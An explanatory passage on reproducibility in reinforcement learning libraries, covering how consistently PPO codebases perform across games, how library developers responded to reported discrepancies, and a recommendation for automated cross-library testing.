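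The agreement between three PPO codebases is somewhat better evidence. Separate teams maintain them, yet with the same settings their scores did not differ significantly in 47 of 56 games. Five runs per game are too few to rule out moderate differences, but the versions of TRPO that Henderson and colleagues tested in 2017 differed much more. This does not show that codebases have improved since then, because the algorithms and tasks were different, and two of the five PPO codebases did very badly.

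Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes. After Hundal and colleagues reported their results, developers of three of the five libraries identified causes or likely causes of the discrepancies. The developers of Baselines and RLlib had not responded to the PPO reports when the paper appeared.

However, ready-made algorithms have also made it easier to mix codebases, as the 23 papers did. Neither Hundal and colleagues nor Gou and Lu measured whether frameworks prevent more bad comparisons than they cause. A study could sample papers from before and after the frameworks became common, repeat their main comparisons, and check whether results from shared code can be reproduced more often. The sample would have to match papers by algorithm, task and computing budget, since groups that use shared code may also be more careful in other ways.

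Hundal and colleagues recommend that library developers test their algorithms against other libraries automatically whenever the code changes. Tianshou's developers replied that they already planned to do so.
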